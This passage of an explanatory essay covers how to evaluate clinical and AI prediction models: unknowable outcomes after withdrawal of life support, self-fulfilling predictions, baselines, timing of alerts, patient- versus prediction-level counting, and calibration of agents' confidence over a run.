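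In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 such patients at an American hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 of them (61.7%), so their outcome with continued treatment is unknowable. For 1,428 of these cases, three specialists from an international panel of 38 had each estimated the chance of recovery, and in many cases at least one saw substantial potential for it.

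Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the unknown labels. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of patients whose life support was withdrawn for whom the model predicted at most a 1% chance of recovery, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue life support.

| How the model treats unknown outcomes | AUROC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients at 1% or less |
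|---|---|---|
| Leaves these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumes none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copies the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Uses all three specialists' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Uses the most hopeful specialist's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The models perform almost identically where their predictions can be checked, but they disagree widely about the patients for whom the decision was hardest to verify. For 323 patients, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. Recalibration wouldn't resolve this, because the models also rank patients differently. One model placed 74 of the patients in the top third for recovery while another placed them in the bottom third.

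The specialists gave their ratings as ranges, and Schoeffer and colleagues used the top of each range, so "1% to 5%" became 5%. This makes the figures in the last two rows more optimistic and explains part of the spread. But the first three rows don't use these ratings, and they still run from 23.4% to 52.0%.

Statistical corrections don't remove the problem either. One of the other models gave extra weight to patients with known outcomes who resembled those whose life support was withdrawn. This correction works only if some patients of every kind continued treatment, but doctors almost never continue it when certain signs of severe brain damage are present. The records must also contain everything that influenced the decision, but families often tell doctors things that nobody records.

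### Predictions that make themselves true

Medical researchers very commonly assume that every decision to withdraw life support was correct, according to Schoeffer and colleagues, who warn that this can create self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose 100 patients share a warning sign, and 20 of them would wake if treatment continued. Doctors believe the sign rules out recovery, so they withdraw life support from all 100. A model trained on the results predicts that the next patient with the sign has no chance of recovery. If doctors withdraw life support from another 100 such patients based on the model's predictions, all of them will die and the model will appear perfectly calibrated, even though 20 of them could have woken.

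A useful warning can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of group A's patients will have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat them all, and only 15% have one, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk fourfold. If the hospital retrains it on the new outcomes, it will predict 15%, and a doctor who takes that to mean the patients are safe may stop the treatment that lowered their risk.

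Recording each patient's treatment helps with group A, because researchers can then see that the low risk belongs to treated patients, but it can't supply the missing recoveries after cardiac arrest. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore suggest predicting something observable that would still help with the decision. One candidate might be how strongly specialists would disagree about a patient, which averaging their estimates hides. A forecast of strong disagreement could give doctors a reason to wait or ask for another opinion before withdrawing life support, though the family still wouldn't know whether the patient will wake.

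## Checking whether a model forecasts or only detects

Even a model trained with later outcomes as labels may learn mainly to recognise people who are already ill. An evaluator can look for this with six checks, from the choice of outcome to the list of people the model would select.

### The right outcome and the right people

The evaluator first scores the model on the event its users want to predict, at the horizon they need. A detector fails this test if its AUROC is much lower for that event than for the present state, as happened with the American diabetes score in Seoul.

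Next, the evaluator removes everyone who is already in the target state. A model fails this check if most of its correct alerts were for those people. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) applies this rule to vineyards, counting only alerts from disease-free days. An alert on such a day is always an error for a model trained to recognise current disease, but here it counts as a correct warning if disease appears a few days later. Rescoring a detector this way measures how useful its errors are as warnings, but the model still hasn't been trained to forecast.

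Some people are in the target state before anyone knows it, such as those with undiagnosed cancer. The model in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* uses past diagnoses to predict the cancer within three years. Diagnoses from the last few weeks before the cancer is found can almost reveal it, and *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* calls them "quasi-symptoms". Retraining the first model without diagnoses from the last 3, 6 or 12 months before the cancer diagnosis lowered its AUROC from 0.879 to 0.843, 0.829 and 0.827 respectively. Excluding the last three months caused most of the drop, but the AUROC was still 0.827 without the last year, so the model doesn't depend mainly on late signs. It may still be detecting some tumours that had been growing for more than a year before diagnosis.

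### Comparing the model with present severity

A model can pass those checks and still add nothing to what staff already see. The third check compares it with a baseline that uses only the current severity of the patient's condition, and the model fails if it predicts no better than the baseline.

The commercial Hypotension Prediction Index warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop too low. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cite a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead. But in one study of 100 surgical patients, the index had a correlation of 0.99 with current blood pressure. Studies that compared the index and current pressure as predictors found that the two performed the same at every threshold. Michard and colleagues blame the way the developers selected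 training data, which taught the model mostly that current pressure predicts later pressure.

The baseline needs the same alert rule as the model. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) found that 56% of the index's on-screen warnings were followed by low blood pressure, compared with 27% of simple alarms set at 72 mmHg. But the index had to stay high for 40 seconds before the warning appeared, while the simple alarm responded to a single reading. When Rellum and colleagues made the simple alarm wait 40 seconds too, the difference largely disappeared. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) includes a baseline comparison in its study design, using a second model that takes only the latest pressure reading.

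For records that rarely change, the natural baseline is to copy the latest value. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, tried to predict the next day's answers to a questionnaire about infection and organ failure that doctors in a German intensive care unit completed daily. Only 3.8% of answers changed from one day to the next, so copying the previous day's answers was 96.2% accurate. One neural network correctly predicted 21% of the changes but wrongly predicted a change in 3.7% of the answers that stayed the same. Because unchanged answers were 25 times as common, its overall accuracy was only 93.4%. A pretrained forecasting model called Chronos-Bolt, after further training on this task, differed from copying in 2 of 281,952 predictions.

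Copying the previous answer never predicts a change, so an evaluator should also report accuracy on the answers that changed. The doctors could see their previous answers while completing the form, so Fracarolli and Riezler can't tell how much of the answers' stability came from that rather than from the patients.

### Results by time to the event

The fourth check is to report performance separately for predictions made long before the event, shortly before it and after it began. A detector performs well only shortly before the event or after it begins.

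In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) applied this check to language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach their length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and set every monitor to raise a false alarm in about 5% of healthy responses. The "probes" in the table are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

| Monitor | Language model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
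|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the length limit | Apertus | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Model's uncertainty about its next words | Apertus | 0.997 | 11% | 536 tokens after |
| Probe | Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe | Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Probe | Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The AUROC depends on each response's highest score, wherever in the response it occurs, so it doesn't measure how early an alarm fires. An alarm that fires only at the length limit has an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping response reaches the limit and hardly any healthy one does. But that alarm is too late to serve as a warning, since the loop has already used up the whole budget.

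Some alarms come before the loop by luck. On Apertus, alarms raised at random did so 25% of the time, so the uncertainty monitor's 11% is worse than chance. The probes on Apertus and Llama did much better than chance, although they may partly track response length, because loops in those models usually start after a healthy response would have ended.

### Cases with the same fixed circumstances

Some people, questions and tasks also have the outcome far more often than others. A model can score well by learning these base rates, as the agent monitors did when they recognised hard tasks. The fifth check compares only cases that share the same fixed circumstances, so a model that has learned only base rates scores about 0.5.

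Fracarolli and Riezler built a score for how likely each questionnaire answer was to change, and it had an AUROC of 0.83. A score based only on how often each question's answer changes, with no information about the patient, reached 0.79. When the comparison was limited to answers to the same question, the first score's AUROC was 0.65.

Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, studied 70 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their models used two hours of phone screenshots to predict whether the person would report suicidal thoughts at the end of that period. The AUROC was 0.83 on later reports from the same people, but about 0.50, no better than guessing, on people the models had not been trained on. The models may therefore have relied partly on identifying people who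 often have such thoughts, which raises an AUROC pooled across people. A clinic deciding when to call a patient needs the AUROC within each person, which measures how well the model distinguishes that person's worse moments from better ones.

### The people a model selects

The last check is to count how many people above the alert threshold later have the event, and to identify which cases the model misses. In the invented clinic of 1,000 patients, the snapshot model's AUROC was only 0.05 lower, but the model chose almost entirely the wrong people.

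*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. Patients over 69 accounted for 24% of hospitalisations and 52% of sepsis cases, but about 60% of the hospitalisations that the model flagged. At the same threshold, the model caught 67% of cases in that age group and 35% of cases in patients under 34. This gap isn't necessarily a flaw in the model, since sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. But a hospital that saw only the overall AUROC of 0.86 wouldn't know that the model missed most sepsis cases in patients under 34.

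### Counting patients or counting predictions

The same study shows how much the result depends on which predictions an evaluator counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the usual patient-level evaluation, each hospitalisation counts once. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. In their prediction-level evaluation, they took a score every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

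| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Suppose a patient triggers alerts on days 2, 4 and 6 and again five hours before developing sepsis on day 9. The patient-level evaluation counts one success and ignores the three false alerts. It also makes the model look better because most patients without sepsis go home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours, so their scores have little time to rise. It is also another way of counting back from the outcome, since nobody treating the patient knows in advance which eight hours will matter.

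The gap won't be this large everywhere. The study cites Wong and colleagues' test at four health systems, where the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per hospitalisation and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. Part of the Boston gap may come from comparing patients only at the same hour of their stay, so that a model gains nothing by assigning higher risk early in the stay, when most sepsis starts.

The patient-level figure measures whether the model flagged a patient at some point before sepsis, and the prediction-level figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. Performance also depends on how a hospital handles alerts. When the researchers simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts blocked later correct ones.

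### Comparing alerts with clinicians' actions

Suppose a doctor orders treatment at 08:00, the model raises an alert at 10:00, and the hospital records the event at 14:00. Yang and colleagues split the lead time into two parts:

Event time − alert time = (recognition time − alert time) + (event time − recognition time)

14:00 − 10:00 = (08:00 − 10:00) + (14:00 − 08:00), or 4 = −2 + 6

The alert comes four hours before the recorded time and two hours after the doctor's. If the hospital had recorded the event at 18:00, the apparent lead time would double to eight hours without any change in the model. The equation applies only to patients with all three times, so an evaluator has to report missed cases separately.

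Yang and colleagues also construct a case in which a model has a perfect AUROC but its alerts are useless. Half of the patients will have a complication, and the doctors correctly suspect exactly those patients and order a test for each. The model's only input is the orders, and it gives a score of 1 to patients with an order and 0 to everyone else. Its AUROC is 1, and its alerts may come days before the complications, but always after the doctors already suspect them. No information has leaked from the future, because the orders were already in the record. Without the orders, the model could only give every patient a 50% risk.

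These calculations always use a proxy for recognition time, and Yang and colleagues compare four. A written note of suspicion is closest to the doctor's thinking, but staff may write it late or not at all. A test order has a clear timestamp but may be part of routine screening. Treatment usually comes later, and a diagnosis code may follow days after the first concern. Yang and colleagues therefore advise choosing a proxy in advance and repeating the analysis with others.

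For a model that forecasts a later outcome, it is enough to evaluate predictions made before the proxy. A claim that the model recognised a change in the patient before the doctors did also requires evidence of when that change became recognisable. Yang and colleagues propose three tests for this:

1. **Validate a reference for the patient's state at each time.** For example, reviewers judge whether a patient is recovering normally three days after pancreatic surgery, using only what was in the record by 06:00. They don't see the model's scores or what happened later, and their cases include patients with and without later complications. Validated rules can replace the reviewers.
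2. **Score the model against that reference.** The evaluator measures AUROC, calibration and the number of false alerts for a given amount of patient time.
3. **Compare the time of the first alert with the recognition proxy.** This shows how often the model was ahead of the clinicians, and by how long.

Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in the 02:00 record but see a clear problem in the 06:00 record, and the doctor orders treatment at 08:00. An alert at 01:00 is a forecast, because nothing was recognisable yet. An alert at 04:00 could be a forecast or a detection. An alert at 07:00 is a detection, but it still comes before the doctor acts. An alert at 10:00 is too late, because the doctor has already ordered treatment.

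The framework is still a proposal, and Yang and colleagues have no patient data showing what the reviews would cost or how often reviewers would agree. If doctors were worried about a patient at 05:00 but wrote nothing down, the model's warning would also seem earlier than it was.

### Calibration over a stay or a run

A model that updates its forecasts should be calibrated at every stage. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 20% risk on both the first and the fifth day, but 30 of them have the event after the first forecast and 10 after the second. The forecasts are correct on average, but they underestimate the risk on the first day and overestimate it on the fifth. The forecast horizon can also shrink with each update. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* describes forecasts of death within 30 days of a patient's first contact with care, so a forecast on day 20 covers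 only the next ten days.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces an AI agent's confidence scores from a run to one number, such as the last, the average or the lowest, and checks that number's calibration. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, object that this can hide bad forecasts during the run. Calibration alone can also reward an uninformative forecast. If 60% of runs succeed, an agent that reports 60% at every step of every run is perfectly calibrated.

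Their alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score, grades every step:

Score = sum over all steps of (weight of the step × log of the probability given to what finally happened)

Scores closer to zero are better. By default, earlier steps have more weight, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for a three-step run. If the run fails, an agent that put its chance of success at 90%, 50% and then 10% scores −1.40, while one that put it at 50%, 30% and then 10% scores −0.48. The two would be equal on a measure based only on the last step. Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent gets the best expected score only by reporting its true chance of success, the prefix value, at every step.

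In a test of the score on 201 runs of a customer-service benchmark, the agent nearly always reported a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating these numbers changed the AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the trajectory score by 5.67. The gain was this large partly because the score uses a logarithm, which penalizes confident errors very heavily. After recalibration, the forecasts were only 0.008 better than giving every run the average success rate, so the agent's confidence contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

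When a run hits a step limit before finishing, its final outcome is unknown, as with a patient who leaves a study. On a shopping benchmark, 145 of 308 runs ended this way, and they were three times as long as the finished ones. Leaving them out probably removes the hardest tasks. Raghu and colleagues show that the correct score needs each run's chance of success when it stopped. Without that, they count these runs as failures, which favours pessimistic forecasts if some would have succeeded. Neither leaving runs out nor counting them as failures is suitable when a monitor stopped them because they looked likely to fail.

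### What a lower score shows

Several of these checks restrict the test population, which often lowers scores for reasons unrelated to whether the model can forecast. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.86 for all patients near Boston but 0.75 for those over 69. The full group includes many easy comparisons between frail 80-year-olds and healthy 25-year-olds, which the older group lacks. Excluding predictions made after a recognition proxy also changes which patients remain, how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model has to predict. Yang and colleagues therefore say that the resulting fall in performance can't measure how much of it came from clinicians' judgement.

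But restriction doesn't always lower a score. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a model for detecting fractures in X-rays.

| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All X-rays | 0.78 |
| Smaller set, with healthy cases chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Healthy cases matched on patient traits such as age and a recent fall | 0.67 |
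| Also matched on hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

Matching removed the model's apparent skill, while a smaller test set made no real difference. Another team's fracture model kept its AUROC of 0.99 after matching, though Badgeley and colleagues had fewer details to match on. A restriction can even raise a score. When Fracarolli and Riezler counted only the answers that doctors had entered themselves, not those the software had filled in automatically, the AUROC for predicting changes rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

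If a model's score drops in a restricted use, the original score doesn't apply to that use. A hospital that wants warnings before doctors suspect sepsis should judge the model by its performance at that stage, whatever caused the drop.

An evaluator can investigate the cause by running a simpler model without the suspect inputs on the same patients, as Kamran and colleagues did for Epic's first sepsis model. If both models lose about the same amount of performance, harder cases or sparser data probably explain the drop. If the original model loses much more, it probably relied on information that the restriction removed.
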